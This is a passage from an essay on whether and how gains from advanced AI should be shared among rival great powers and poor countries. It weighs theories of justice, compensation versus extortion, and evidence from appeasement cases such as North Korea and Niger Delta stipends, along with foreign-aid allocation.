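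Barry called this justice as mutual advantage. He preferred justice as impartiality, which looks for terms that people could reasonably accept whatever their bargaining power. His main objection to mutual advantage, as Lister (2010) explains in *Justice and Reciprocity*, was that a much stronger side can dominate the other instead of cooperating. Rules would then count as just if they left the weaker side slightly better off than domination would. For example, a country with a decisive strategic advantage could keep 99% of AI's gains and hand out the rest, and everyone would still have benefited.

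The mutual-advantage tradition does not have to reward threats, though. David Gauthier, one of its best-known modern defenders, argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that bargaining should start from what each party would have if nobody had gained by making anyone else worse off. In his example, masters offer to free their slaves if the slaves agree to keep serving voluntarily. Once free, the former slaves see no reason to keep the agreement, because only the coercion had made it attractive. In the toy bargain, Gauthier would ignore the laggard's ability to sabotage, so the laggard would get 25 instead of 40.

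Peter Vanderschraaf, who also defends justice as mutual advantage, objects that Gauthier assumed part of the morality he set out to derive. In a passage that Eriksson (2022) quotes in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, he argues that property rights should result from the bargain and that Gauthier was wrong to assume them at the start. This objection looks right for nuclear-armed states. The former slaves could walk away because the coercion had ended, but a rival state still has its missiles after it signs a deal. A purely self-interested government would have no reason to bargain as if it had no missiles. Anyone who wants to exclude threats from a deal between such states probably needs moral grounds for doing so.

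### People who can neither help nor harm

Excluding threats would reduce China's share, but it would not give Malawi a share. The usual objection to justice as mutual advantage, called the vulnerability objection, is that it gives nothing to people who can neither contribute to a joint project nor disrupt it. Gauthier accepted much of this. According to a description that Van Schoelandt (2022) quotes in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, he held that animals, children, the severely disabled and future generations are not parties to the agreement, because they offer nothing that able adults could not get without them.

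Hardly any country is that helpless, and Malawians already work and trade with the rest of the world. But Eriksson argues that being able to contribute something is not enough, because self-interested partners will include people only if they add more than they take out. The same is true of people who offer only to do no harm, since whether they are worth paying depends on how much damage they could do.

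In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), Vanderschraaf replied that the objection assumes only contributors may benefit. He later built a model to show that self-interested people could share with everyone. In each round, a provider has a good to divide with a partner. An active partner can destroy the good if the offer is too low, while an inactive partner can do nothing. People change roles at random, and everyone is inactive some of the time. The rule is to give half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one. Anyone who gives an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty, and active partners reject every offer from a guilty provider. This punishment makes it worthwhile to share even with people who cannot retaliate, and everyone does better than if providers kept everything.

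Eriksson answers that the contributors could do better still by excluding anyone who can never contribute. Suppose nine people produce 900 in total and a tenth can never produce anything. Sharing with everyone gives each person 90. If the nine can tell who the tenth person is, they can leave that person out and have 100 each. They would still insure one another against illness or bad luck, but they would have no selfish reason to punish someone for neglecting the tenth. The model works when people expect to be helpless themselves. In one version, a provider whose partners are always inactive gains from sharing with everyone only if it is inactive itself more than about 29% of the time, and the United States does not expect to be in Malawi's position that often.

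Van Schoelandt separates three complaints about mutual advantage: that it can never protect the vulnerable, that it cannot guarantee their protection, and that it probably will not protect them. Vanderschraaf's model is a reply only to the first. Van Schoelandt concedes that no guarantee is possible, so defenders have to argue that nobody should demand one. The third complaint matters most for sharing AI's gains, and whether it holds depends on the circumstances. On Eriksson's account, a rich country has little reason to include people if it can easily tell that they will never be useful to it.

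The economist Robert Sugden agrees that helping the vulnerable is not mutually advantageous. But in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (2021), he argues that on David Hume's theory, people still have a duty of humanity to help them, though not a duty of justice. Malawians could then appeal to other people's compassion, but they would have no claim to a share of AI's gains.

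Lister would give them somewhat more. He thinks fair sharing depends on others being willing to do their part, but he distinguishes people who refuse to contribute from people who cannot. People who refuse fail to treat others as equals, whereas a severely disabled person who produces little has disrespected no one. He also thinks duties to share fairly are limited where no institution can assure people that others will do the same, though duties to save people from starvation are not. On this view, a hungry Malawian has a claim to food now, but a full claim to a fair share of AI's profits would require an international scheme. Rawls did at least recognise a duty to help set up just arrangements where none exist, if doing so is not too burdensome.

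### Compensation and extortion

Paying China to give up frontier research looks like compensation, while paying a gang of hackers to leave a data centre alone looks like extortion, even though in both cases a government is paying for restraint.

The best-known argument for compensating people who give up a risky activity comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a state that bans a man with epilepsy from driving because he might have a seizure at the wheel. The ban may be justified, but other people are safer because he gives up driving, so they should compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by covering the extra cost of taxis. The man's claim is strong because driving is an ordinary activity, he might never have hurt anyone by doing it, and everyone else still gets to drive.

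A pact in which China stops and the United States continues resembles this ban. In the worked bargain between a leader and its rival, the rival would get 22 from racing and 32 from splitting the gains evenly. At most 22 of the 32 could be compensation for what the rival gave up, and the other 10 came from its bargaining position. Nozick might have approved less than 22, since he wanted to compensate people for being at a disadvantage, not necessarily for everything they lost.

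Whether China was entitled to do the research is harder to settle. If a race carries a 10% chance of destroying everything, frontier research looks more like playing Russian roulette with other people's heads than like driving, and nobody should be paid to stop doing that. But the United States cannot use this argument while it continues its own research, unless it can show that its research is much safer. If both countries stopped, neither would owe the other anything for stopping. They might still owe something to countries they had already put at risk, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest.

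Nozick also discussed payments that amount to blackmail. Suppose your neighbour plans to put up an ugly building on his own land. You would be better off if he did not exist, but he has a right to build, and you can fairly pay him to give up the plan. But if he drew up the plans only so that you would pay him to drop them, the deal gives you nothing you would not have had without him. Nozick did not count that as a productive exchange and thought the state could prohibit it.

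A frontier programme that a country starts only to sell it off is like the second neighbour's building, but China's programme is different because China wants AI for its own reasons. Motives are often mixed, and a government might keep a failing laboratory open longer because it expected an offer. The fair payment would then cover what the laboratory was worth to its owner, with nothing added for the alarm it caused.

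Refusing to sell something is different again. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chip-making machines, the United States would be no worse off than if the Dutch company ASML had never existed. The same is true of Samsung when its workers strike, at least if the company has no prior claim to their labour. These are cases of hard bargaining, though the terms may be unfair for other reasons, such as a monopoly over something that everyone needs. An engineer who threatens to leak a model's weights is threatening to make others worse off than they would have been without the engineer, and already has a duty not to leak them.

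A state that threatens to attack a data centre may also have a fair claim to compensation. In the earlier example based on Katzke and Futerman's argument, the United States could pay a nuclear-armed state 15 not to attack a superintelligence project that would cost that state 20 if finished. If the project would strip that state of its security, the United States is the one making the other side worse off, and fair compensation might then be 20, which is more than the bribe. A weaker country without missiles that stood to lose the same 20 would have an equally good claim, even if nobody had thought of paying it. But a state would have no claim, however well armed, if it lost only its ability to bully its neighbours.

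Someone can also use a threat to get what they are already owed. Suppose Malawi has a fair claim to the $10 billion and says it will host an unregulated AI laboratory unless the money arrives. It is then like a worker who threatens to smash the shop window unless his employer pays last month's wages. The threat is wrong, but he is still owed the wages.

In all these cases, any fair claim comes from something the recipient was entitled to do, has suffered or was already owed. The ability to cause damage does not strengthen that claim. But applying this test requires some agreement about what countries are entitled to do. No treaty settles who may build frontier AI, so the United States and China can each describe their own research as a right and the other's as a threat.

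### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) proposes that great powers agree to share future resources while they are still unsure which of them would otherwise prevail. This resembles Rawls's idea of committing to rules in advance, except that the uncertainty is real. Forethought's shorter version of the argument, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, holds that such deals tend to reflect "mutual benefit rather than bargaining power".

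In Forethought's example, the winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Both sides value resources logarithmically, so each tenfold increase is worth the same to them. A 50% chance of winning is worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is two tenfold steps above 1 and two below 10,000. An even split would give each side 5,000. As one side becomes more likely to win, it demands more and there is less to gain from a deal. The last column below assumes that the two sides divide those gains evenly.

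| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Gains from a deal | Weaker side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 1% | 98% | 50% |
| **70%** | 6% | 94% | 47% |
| **90%** | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| **99%** | 91% | 9% | 4% |

Waiting reduces the expected gains from a deal, even though the odds might move back towards even. If a 90% chance of winning were equally likely to become 81% or 99%, the expected gains would fall from 60% of the total to 46%. Forethought shows that this holds for any starting odds, as long as both sides agree on the odds and neither expects them to drift in a particular direction.

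Early deals give the weaker side more than its strength alone would suggest. A side with a 10% chance of winning gets 30% of the resources because both sides dislike risk. If they cared only about the average amount they would get, they would gain nothing from a deal, and a 10% chance would be worth about 10%.

But bargaining power still affects the terms, because it changes the odds. Suppose China has a 10% chance of winning and then acquires malware that could cripple American data centres, which raises its chance to 30%. Its share of the deal rises from 30% to 47%. The extra 17 points are a threat advantage, like Matthew's three evenings. The terms match Rawls's equal starting point only when the odds are even, and then only because the two sides happen to be equally strong. Rawls wanted people to set their strength aside whatever it was. Forethought acknowledges the difference, calling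 the uncertainty a partial veil of ignorance. Its claim about mutual benefit seems too strong except when the race is close.

The winner also has to keep the agreement after winning. Forethought considers having both powers grow at the same pace so that neither can pull ahead, building AI systems that enforce the terms even against their own government, and creating a joint military force to police the deal. It is unsure whether any of these would work, but is more hopeful than not. Growing at the same pace would create only a modus vivendi, which would last as long as the balance of power did. A shorter agreement would be less frightening to sign, and there is a partial precedent in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. But whichever side was stronger at the review could demand better terms, so both might race to be ahead by then.

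### Countries with no chance of leading

In Forethought's model, a country with a 1% chance of winning can get about 4% of all future resources if the two sides divide the gains evenly, while a country with no chance gets only what it would have had anyway. Malawi, for example, would not improve the prospects of the United States or China by signing a deal, so neither has a selfish reason to offer it anything in return. The vulnerability objection therefore applies here too, although the gains come from uncertainty about who will win rather than from contributions to a joint project.

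The deal could even make such countries worse off. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed in the Treaty of Tordesillas to divide newly discovered lands along a line in the Atlantic, before either knew how much land lay on each side. The terms may have been reasonable for both of them, but nobody consulted the people who lived there. Forethought argues that early deals generally hurt nobody and that everyone who signs expects to benefit, but two powers that divided up all future resources would be allocating things that other people also had a claim to.

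An early deal does offer the poor a chance to ask for a share while the powers can grant one and still benefit. At even odds, the United States and China could set aside 10% of future resources for everyone else and still have 4,500 units each, when either would have settled for 100. Once the leader's chance of winning reaches 99%, the total gain from a deal is only 9% of all resources, so a 10% reserve would leave at least one of them worse off than if they had taken their chances. Forethought mentions that the powers could spend some of the surplus on moral public goods, meaning causes they both care about. The model doesn't require this, so advocates of the fairness rationale would have to press for it early.

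Rawls's procedure would require much more. Under a complete veil of ignorance, negotiators would not know whether they represented Americans or Malawians, so they would be very unlikely to accept a deal that left Malawi with nothing. No real negotiator is in that position, but people can still use the procedure to judge a deal others made.

Poor countries that already own a small claim on AI's gains could make a different kind of early deal, one that protects them if those gains turn out to be small. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob will have 100 units if the world becomes very rich and 10 if it does not, with equal odds. He dislikes risk, so he prefers to give up 30 units in the rich future in return for 8 more in the poor one, which leaves him with 70 or 18. A country with little to fall back on might sensibly make the same trade.

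It could also trade away far too much. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests capping the share of their future claim that people can sign away, perhaps at 10%.

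## Whether paying those who threaten buys peace or invites more threats

The United States could decide that China has no fair claim to the $10 billion from the opening example and still pay it for the sake of peace. Paying makes sense only if it brings peace, and it could have the opposite effect in four ways. Other countries might start dangerous AI programmes to sell them. China might use the money to become stronger and then ask for more. Onlookers might conclude that the United States gives in to pressure. And if the United States paid in technology, it might bring China close enough to the lead to make racing worthwhile.

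### Threats made for sale

Suppose the United States offered $8 billion to any country that closed a dangerous AI project. A country that could start one for $2 billion would expect to profit if it had more than a one-in-four chance of being paid to close it. If five countries succeeded at this, the United States would spend $40 billion closing projects that existed only because of its offer, and any of them might cause an accident before it closed. This is a form of moral hazard, people's tendency to create more danger when someone else bears the consequences.

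Something similar happened in the carbon market set up under the Kyoto climate treaty. Chemical plants could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making refrigerant. The credits were worth many times the cost of destroying the gas, and some plants made more of it when they could earn credits than when they could not.

Few countries could follow the example of those plants by starting a frontier AI programme, since a convincing one needs billions of dollars, scarce chips and good engineers. The hazard is greater with cheap threats, such as hacking a data centre or leaking a model, and with countries that already have a programme, because they need only make it look more alarming.

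A recipient can also use its payment to build a stronger threat. In the toy bargain, the ability to commit sabotage raised the laggard's share from 25 to 40. If suitable malware costs 5, a laggard that has just received 25 can buy it and ask for 15 more next time. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) treats this as a general problem, since some of the things that states bargain over change what each can demand later. Chips and model weights clearly have this effect, vaccines hardly do, and cash falls in between because the recipient can spend it on chips or on vaccines.

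The worry about onlookers goes back at least to Machiavelli, who warned that people who yield to a threat usually face further demands (Treisman 2004, *Rational Appeasement*). In the modern version, a chain store faces possible competitors in many towns. A price war against the first competitor loses money, but it may keep the others out, because they do not know whether the store enjoys a fight. If the store gave way at once, they would all move in. By this reasoning, the United States should refuse to pay China even if paying were cheaper than refusing, because Russia and hacker gangs would be watching.

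### When a laggard catches up

Paying in technology has a further danger, which depends on how bitter the rivalry is and how far behind the recipient starts. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to deploy a powerful technology that both learn more about over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that harms both sides. Each state would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster. In the model, enmity is how much a state minds losing.

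In a simplified example, a laggard is deciding whether to deploy its rough system now. If it waits, it will certainly lose the race. If it deploys, it has some chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which would do it 100 units of harm. The expected gain from deploying is the chance of winning times the harm of losing the race. The expected harm is 10% of how much worse a disaster is than losing, since the laggard would have lost anyway.

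| Laggard | Cost of losing | Chance of winning by gambling | Expected gain | Expected cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderate rival** | 30 | 20% | 6 | 7 | Wait |
| **Bitter and capable rival** | 60 | 20% | 12 | 4 | Gamble |
| **Bitter but weak rival** | 60 | 5% | 3 | 4 | Wait |

If the leader shares enough knowledge for the laggard to catch up, the laggard can build a system as good as the rough one but with only a 1% chance of disaster, and it will probably deploy it. If the laggard is a bitter and capable rival, sharing cuts the risk from its system from 10% to 1%. With either of the other kinds of laggard, sharing raises that risk from zero to 1%, because they would otherwise have waited. The full model gives the same pattern under a fairly wide range of assumptions, including more than two racers.

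China looks more like the capable rival than the weak one. It is harder to judge whether it is a bitter enough rival, but Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that its race with the United States will intensify as AGI gets closer. Sharing technology could therefore calm China but also draw a middling power that had given up into the race. Stafford and colleagues also suspect that extra racers would make everyone more reckless, because each would have less hope of being first to a version that is both safe and effective. The knowledge-sharing pact that Stafford and Trager propose avoids some of this by requiring the laggard to stop its research, but the pact holds only when the gap between the two sides is of certain sizes.

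Even sharing safety research can backfire. In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where enmity is fairly low, both states hold back their most powerful systems as long as deploying one carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. Below about 17%, both deploy them at every stage of the race. If the leader shared a technique that cut the risk from 21% to 16%, both states would start deploying these systems with most of the danger still in place. A technique that removed nearly all of the danger would still help, and so would a modest one if both states were already deploying these systems.

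Lower enmity, by contrast, never increases the risk of disaster in the model. If a share of the gains reduced the harm losing would do to the bitter rival from 60 to 30, the rival would stop gambling and wait. This is a good reason to share AI's proceeds before sharing its methods. For a rival that fears domination, a security guarantee may do more than money. The model has a fixed pace of research and only three levels of knowledge, and Stafford and colleagues caution against using it as a general argument for widening or narrowing the gap between great powers.

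### When conceding makes sense

Political scientists have worked out conditions under which giving in to a threat makes sense. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, considers a state that is losing power to a rising rival and does not know how much the rival wants. Conceding is better than fighting if the rival's aims are limited, but if they are unlimited, the state does better to fight early, before it weakens further. Usually the declining state makes a series of concessions.

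Suppose a declining state would lose 40 units in a conflict with a rival now. It could instead concede 10, which would satisfy a rival with limited aims. A rival with unlimited aims would take the concession and start a conflict later, when the weakened state would lose another 70. The state's total loss from conceding would therefore be either 10 or 80. Conceding has a lower expected loss than conflict now if the chance that the rival's aims are unlimited is below 43%. If power were shifting faster, so that the state would lose 150 in the later conflict, that chance would have to be below 20%.

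How this applies to AI depends on who is gaining ground. If China is catching up, the United States is the declining state, and small concessions would let it find out whether China stops asking for more. But AI may change the balance of power too quickly for several rounds of concessions. If the United States is pulling away, China must choose between accepting what it can get and attacking American data centres while it still can. A generous early offer then looks more attractive, because the United States would not be weaker if the offer failed.

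Treisman addresses the worry that conceding to one challenger will encourage others who are watching. The chain store can afford a price war in every town, but states have limited armies and budgets. Imagine an empire that expects a challenge from its eastern neighbour and then one from its western neighbour. Each challenge is over territory worth 15, and each fight uses up resources worth 10. A strong empire that fights in the east wins the territory and comes out 5 ahead. But its army is then so depleted that it could win back only half of the western territory, worth 7.5, which is less than the resources it would use up by fighting. The western neighbour can see this, so it attacks and the empire gives way. If the empire had conceded in the east, its threat to fight in the west would have been believable, and it would have kept the western territory, worth 15, without fighting.

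Conceding does not ruin the empire's reputation here because even a strong empire would have conceded. The western neighbour must still believe there is at least a 60% chance that the empire is strong. Treisman also shows that a state with limited resources should demand less from opponents who have less to lose from fighting, and should do so before they make any threat.

Britain may have benefited from following this logic. It backed down in three disputes with the United States between 1895 and 1902, when the Boer War was tying up as many as 300,000 of its troops. France did not conclude that Britain was weak. When the two countries' forces met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France withdrew. Spain under Philip IV, by contrast, fought nearly everywhere to protect its reputation, ran short of money and troops, and faced more revolts and attacks as a result. Treisman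 offers these cases as illustrations, not tests. Other research he cites has found only sketchy evidence that backing down makes a state look irresolute.

On this theory, hackers would learn very little about a government's resolve if it paid China, because even a resolute government might pay a nuclear-armed rival with a frontier AI programme. They would learn a great deal if it paid another gang of hackers, because that gang's situation would be so similar to their own. Paying China could also free up money and attention for dealing with other threats.

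Two of Treisman's conditions are harder to meet. The first is that fighting must leave the state weaker, and he accepts that conceding would never be the right strategy if fighting made it stronger. A war or a long campaign of sabotage would probably weaken a state, but an AI race might leave the leader with better AI and more power to deter everyone else. The second is that the opponent must not be able to use the concession to destroy the state in a single round, because giving in would then never be rational. Handing over the weights of a model that could automate AI research might be such a concession, but paying $10 billion would not be.

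### Oil for a nuclear freeze

The best-known attempt to pay a dangerous state for restraint is the Agreed Framework of October 1994 between the United States and North Korea. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon, stop building two larger reactors, and let international inspectors check its compliance. In return it would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

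The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years. North Korea never finished the two reactors it was building, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. The United States spent about $400 million on the oil, which is very cheap if the deal stopped their construction.

But North Korea was also secretly acquiring technology to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb, at sites the inspectors did not visit. The United States confronted it in October 2002, and oil deliveries stopped soon after. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and restarted Yongbyon. Throughout the freeze it had stored some 8,000 used fuel rods containing enough plutonium for several bombs. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

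Critics say North Korea took the money and cheated. Defenders reply that the United States was slow to deliver too. Oil shipments often came late, and builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002. One episode does support the worry about manufactured threats. In 1998 American officials grew suspicious of a large underground site at Kumchang-ri, where inspectors later found empty tunnels. North Korea demanded compensation for letting them see it and received more than half a million tons of food at around the time it agreed, though American officials denied that the food was payment for access.

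North Korea is only one case, and nobody can know what it would have done without a deal. It might have built dozens of bombs by 2002, or a war might have stopped it. The case is still informative, because North Korea kept to the freeze where inspectors could check it but broke the spirit of the agreement where they could not.

### Stipends in the Niger Delta

In 2009 Nigeria began paying militants who had been bombing pipelines and kidnapping oil workers in the Niger Delta, where the country produces its oil. Attacks on oil installations had peaked between 2007 and 2009, according to LSE (2020). Each militant who stopped fighting received 65,000 naira a month, then worth about $420, and was promised job training. The monthly payments to 30,000 people cost roughly $150 million a year.

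Attacks fell sharply and much of the lost oil output came back. At $80 a barrel, roughly the price in 2010, restoring about 5,000 barrels a day would have covered the cost of the stipends. That is a small fraction of the output the attacks had shut down. But the army had launched an offensive a few months before the amnesty, and there was no similar region without stipends to compare with, so it is hard to say how much the stipends contributed to the peace.

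Communities that had not fought received much less. The government left their roads, water and electricity to a separate Ministry of Niger Delta Affairs (Niger Delta Dialogue, 2021). The constitution gives oil-producing states at least 13% of oil revenue, but many of the communities that produce the oil remained polluted and poor. "No water, no light, no road," a community leader in the village of Yeneka says in Reuters' *Tensions in the Niger Delta*. A militant's stipend was more than three times the national minimum wage that Nigeria set in 2011. Besides any resentment this caused, it showed young men in places like Yeneka that they could get more money by fighting than by waiting peacefully.

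Some of them seem to have drawn that conclusion. About 20,000 militants accepted the amnesty by the October 2009 deadline, and the government later let in roughly 10,000 more. According to allAfrica's *Amnesty for Niger Delta Militants*, which reports on doctoral research, the payments and large contracts for former militants were still attracting armed men years later. These men were active even in Ogoniland, whose people had led a non-violent campaign against the oil industry in the 1990s.

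Nigeria found the payments very hard to stop. President Muhammadu Buhari took office in 2015 planning to let the programme expire and invest in the region instead. When stipends were three months late, a former militant leader warned of catastrophe. The News' *Amnesty programme for ex-Niger Delta militants continues* (2016) reported that by January 2016 the government had decided to keep a smaller version of the programme, amid fears in the oil sector that ending it would bring more unrest. A new group, the Niger Delta Avengers, still began bombing pipelines that year and helped push Nigeria's oil output to its lowest level in more than two decades. The government then cleared the backlog of stipends to the end of 2016 and released another 30 billion naira, about $98 million, according to Campbell, an Africa specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations.

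About fifteen years into the programme, recipients asked for 150,000 naira a month, as National Point Daily reported. The naira had lost so much value that this was worth only about $100, a quarter of the original stipend's dollar value, so the request is weak evidence of the growing demands that critics of appeasement predict. *Post-amnesty peacebuilding and restiveness in the Niger Delta* rejects the idea that former militants are insatiable and blames the programme for failing to give them a place in the ordinary economy. In January 2026 the chairman of one group of recipients was still warning that peace was at risk, according to allAfrica's *Niger Delta Peace At Risk Without Support for Otuaro, Says Amnesty Leader* (2026). By then Nigeria had paid for more than sixteen years without reaching a point at which it could safely stop.

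### Evidence from comparison groups

Liberia provides better evidence about individual fighters. Blattman and Annan's *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (2016) studied 1,123 men. Most were former fighters, and many were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. About half, chosen by lottery, were offered farm training, counselling, and the tools and supplies to start. Fourteen months after the programme ended, men who had accepted were farming more, earning more from it and spending about a fifth fewer hours on illicit work. They also showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries in the war in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire.

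The most useful result came from a supply problem that left some men without all their farming supplies and expecting a later cash payment instead. These men reduced their illicit and mercenary work the most, probably because they might have missed the payment if they had gone off to fight. However, the lottery did not decide who had to wait, so this comparison is less reliable than the main one. The men also reported their own behaviour. They were poor and had few other options, so a state with a nuclear arsenal may not respond in the same way to a promise of more money.

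In the Philippines, aid given according to need led to more violence. Crost, Johnston and Felter (2014), in *Aid Under Fire*, examined a $180 million anti-poverty programme, financed by the World Bank, that let villages choose small building projects. Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province qualified, so some just missed out despite being almost as poor as others that qualified.

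In a draft of the study, Crost, Felter and Johnston (2012) compared places on either side of this line. Before the programme, the two groups had suffered almost the same number of casualties in fighting between the army and insurgents. During the programme, places that just qualified averaged 0.07 to 0.11 more casualties a month than those that just missed out. That increase is about as large as the total monthly casualties in the average municipality in the sample. If the effect was the same in all 184 municipalities that took part, the programme led to 470 to 720 additional casualties over three years.

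Most of the increase came in the six months before any money arrived, when officials were presenting the programme and municipalities could still decline it. Insurgents started most of the fights, and soldiers suffered most of the casualties. Communist and separatist rebels became more violent, but criminal gangs did not. This suggests that the rebels wanted to sabotage a programme that might win people over to the government, the explanation favoured in the published version. Another possibility, raised in the draft, is that rebels attacked to make local officials pay them to let the programme go ahead.

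The finding applies best to municipalities near the line, as casualties were lower in the poorest ones. Another study of the programme, based on newspaper reports, found that it reduced casualties in at least one of the country's conflicts. Small projects by the American army in Iraq also reduced attacks, perhaps because soldiers guarded them and insurgents had little time to prepare. So the first finding is a poor reason to give up on aid, but it shows that a donor who ignores armed groups may still have to deal with them, because rebels with no claim to money for poor villages could stop some of those villages from getting it.

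### Terms that make payment safer

The four cases differ in whether the payer checked for restraint, spread out the payments, and fixed in advance who could receive them.

| | Checks on restraint | Instalments | Eligibility fixed in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North Korea** | At Yongbyon only | Yearly oil | Yes, a single recipient | Plutonium freeze for eight years, secret work on uranium |
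| **Niger Delta** | Weak | Monthly, with no end date | No, the list grew by half | Fewer attacks at first, then new militants |
| **Liberia** | None | By accident, for some men | Yes, by lottery | Less illicit work, especially among men expecting cash |
| **Philippines** | None | Yearly grants | Yes, by poverty ranking | More attacks before the money arrived |

No feature guarantees success, and four cases are far too few to separate the features' effects. Checks on restraint probably matter most when the recipient is a government, because a government can hide a programme. A deal with China would have to cover every route to the dangerous capability, including data centres abroad and research that needs little computing power. It should also remove anything China could use to resume quickly, as North Korea used its stored fuel rods. For example, the United States could pay for chips to leave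 China instead of paying China to leave them idle.

Paying in instalments gives the recipient a reason to keep the deal, but only while the remaining payments are worth more than cheating. Suppose the United States paid China the $10 billion in ten yearly instalments of $1 billion, and breaking the deal would be worth $3 billion to China. China would have reason to cheat after the eighth payment, when only $2 billion remained. The United States could prevent this by holding back $4 billion until the end, if the danger had passed by then. If the danger remained, the payments would have to continue, and the United States could end up in Nigeria's position.

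Fixing eligibility in advance removes the reason to create a new threat, but only if people believe the list will stay closed, and Nigeria's list did not. For AI, the safest rule would be to pay only for programmes that existed on a date before anyone announced the offer, and to measure their size by the chips installed on that date. The Philippine programme had a clear rule that no village could influence, but it was still attacked by insurgents, outsiders who expected to lose if it succeeded. The long gap between announcement and delivery gave them time to act. An AI deal could have similar enemies, such as generals whose projects it would close, so its designers should identify them early and keep the gap short.

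All these terms become much less binding if the payer gains a decisive strategic advantage, because the recipient can no longer punish it for stopping. In the worked bargain, the rival was due to receive 32 after the leader had built AGI and could have expected 22 from racing. It should therefore take the deal only if it thinks the leader is at least 69% likely to pay. Even if the leader offered its maximum of 42, the rival would need to be 52% sure. A winner might keep paying because its citizens wanted it to, or because the sum was trivial next to its gains. That is believable for 1% of a vast fortune but much less so for a third of it. Damage to its reputation would hardly deter a winner from stopping if it no longer needed anyone's trust. The leader could protect the rival by paying most of the money before its lead becomes decisive, or by giving the rival joint control over its data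 centres, but either would also give the rival more means to threaten the leader for better terms.

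## Whether the poor gain when strategy directs the money

A payment that keeps the peace between great powers may do nothing for a poor country like Malawi beyond preserving that peace. But governments rarely give money away for a single reason, and strategic gifts often go to countries where many people are poor, so some of the benefit could reach them. The largest body of evidence on whether it does comes from foreign aid. Rich countries gave at least $200 billion in 2022, about five times as much as in 1960 after adjusting for inflation, according to *Aid effectiveness and donor motives* (Dreher, Lang and Reinsberg, 2024), a review of research on why donors give and what their aid achieves.

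Donors seldom admit to strategic motives, so researchers mostly infer them from who gets the money. Giving more aid to poorer countries suggests that donors are responding to need, while giving more to allies suggests a strategic motive.

### Who gets aid

The best-known test is Alesina and Dollar's *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (2000), which compared average aid over five-year periods between 1970 and 1994 with recipients' income, openness to trade, democracy, colonial history and voting record at the United Nations. Colonial ties and political alliances mattered most, although countries that became democracies also got more aid. France gave mainly to its former colonies, and Japan favoured countries that voted with it at the UN. About a third of American aid went to Egypt and Israel. The Nordic countries paid more attention to poverty.

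How far strategy outweighed need is less certain than the study's reputation suggests. In the abstract of their working paper, Alesina and Dollar wrote that political considerations dictated aid "much more than" recipients' needs and policies did, but they changed this to "as much" in the published version. Voting records are also a crude measure of friendship, since two countries can agree about apartheid even if neither has paid the other.

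Donors do give more to poorer countries. Dreher and colleagues cite an estimate by Sarah Bermeo that a country with 1% lower income per person gets 0.55% more aid, so a country half as rich as its neighbour would get about 46% more. This may overstate donors' concern for the poor, because a poor government's cooperation is cheaper to buy. The poorest fifth of countries got at most 5.25% of all aid in any year between 1960 and 2013. Paul Collier and David Dollar calculated in 2002 that allocating aid by the number of poor people would lift nearly twice as many of them out of poverty as the existing allocation.

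Aid also misses the poor for practical reasons, not just strategic ones. Ryan Briggs looked at 1,400 World Bank and African Development Bank projects in 17 African countries and found that richer regions tended to get more of them. He later surveyed the World Bank staff who lead projects. They believed aid worked better in poorer or more remote places, but avoided those places because projects there were harder to run. People distributing AI purely according to need would also be tempted to start in the capital, where the electricity is reliable.

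### What a vote is worth

Patterns like these can't prove that donors give aid for strategic reasons, because a donor's allies may also be needier or better at asking. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used a situation closer to an experiment. Ten of the 15 seats on the UN Security Council, which can authorise sanctions and war, go to countries that serve for two years and cannot stand for immediate re-election. A developing country that joins therefore has a vote worth buying for two years and then loses it, while its poverty usually changes little.

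Kuziemko and Werker compared the American aid each country received during its term on the UN Security Council with the aid it received in other years, using records from 1946 to 2001 and adjusting for worldwide and regional trends. Aid was 59% higher during the term. For a country receiving the sample average of about $26 million a year, in 1996 dollars, that would mean an extra $16 million. The estimate is imprecise and meets only the loosest usual standard for statistical significance.

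More convincing evidence comes from grouping years by how many New York Times articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. In the third of years with the most coverage, which included most of the Korean War and the first Gulf War, American aid to council members rose by nearly 170%. In the quietest third it did not rise. Adjusting for recipients' income and politics reduces the 170% to about 110%, partly because the data then cover fewer countries and years. Countries campaign for seats years in advance, so they can't choose a term in which their vote will be valuable. Cameroon and Angola, for example, could not have known that they would be on the council when the United States wanted support for invading Iraq in 2003.

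The timing also suggests that the United States was paying for votes:

| Year | Difference in American aid |
|---|---|
| **Year before election to the council** | −4% |
| **Year of election** | +52% |
| **First year of the term** | +55% |
| **Second year of the term** | +104% |
| **First year afterwards** | +22% |
| **Second year afterwards** | +16% |

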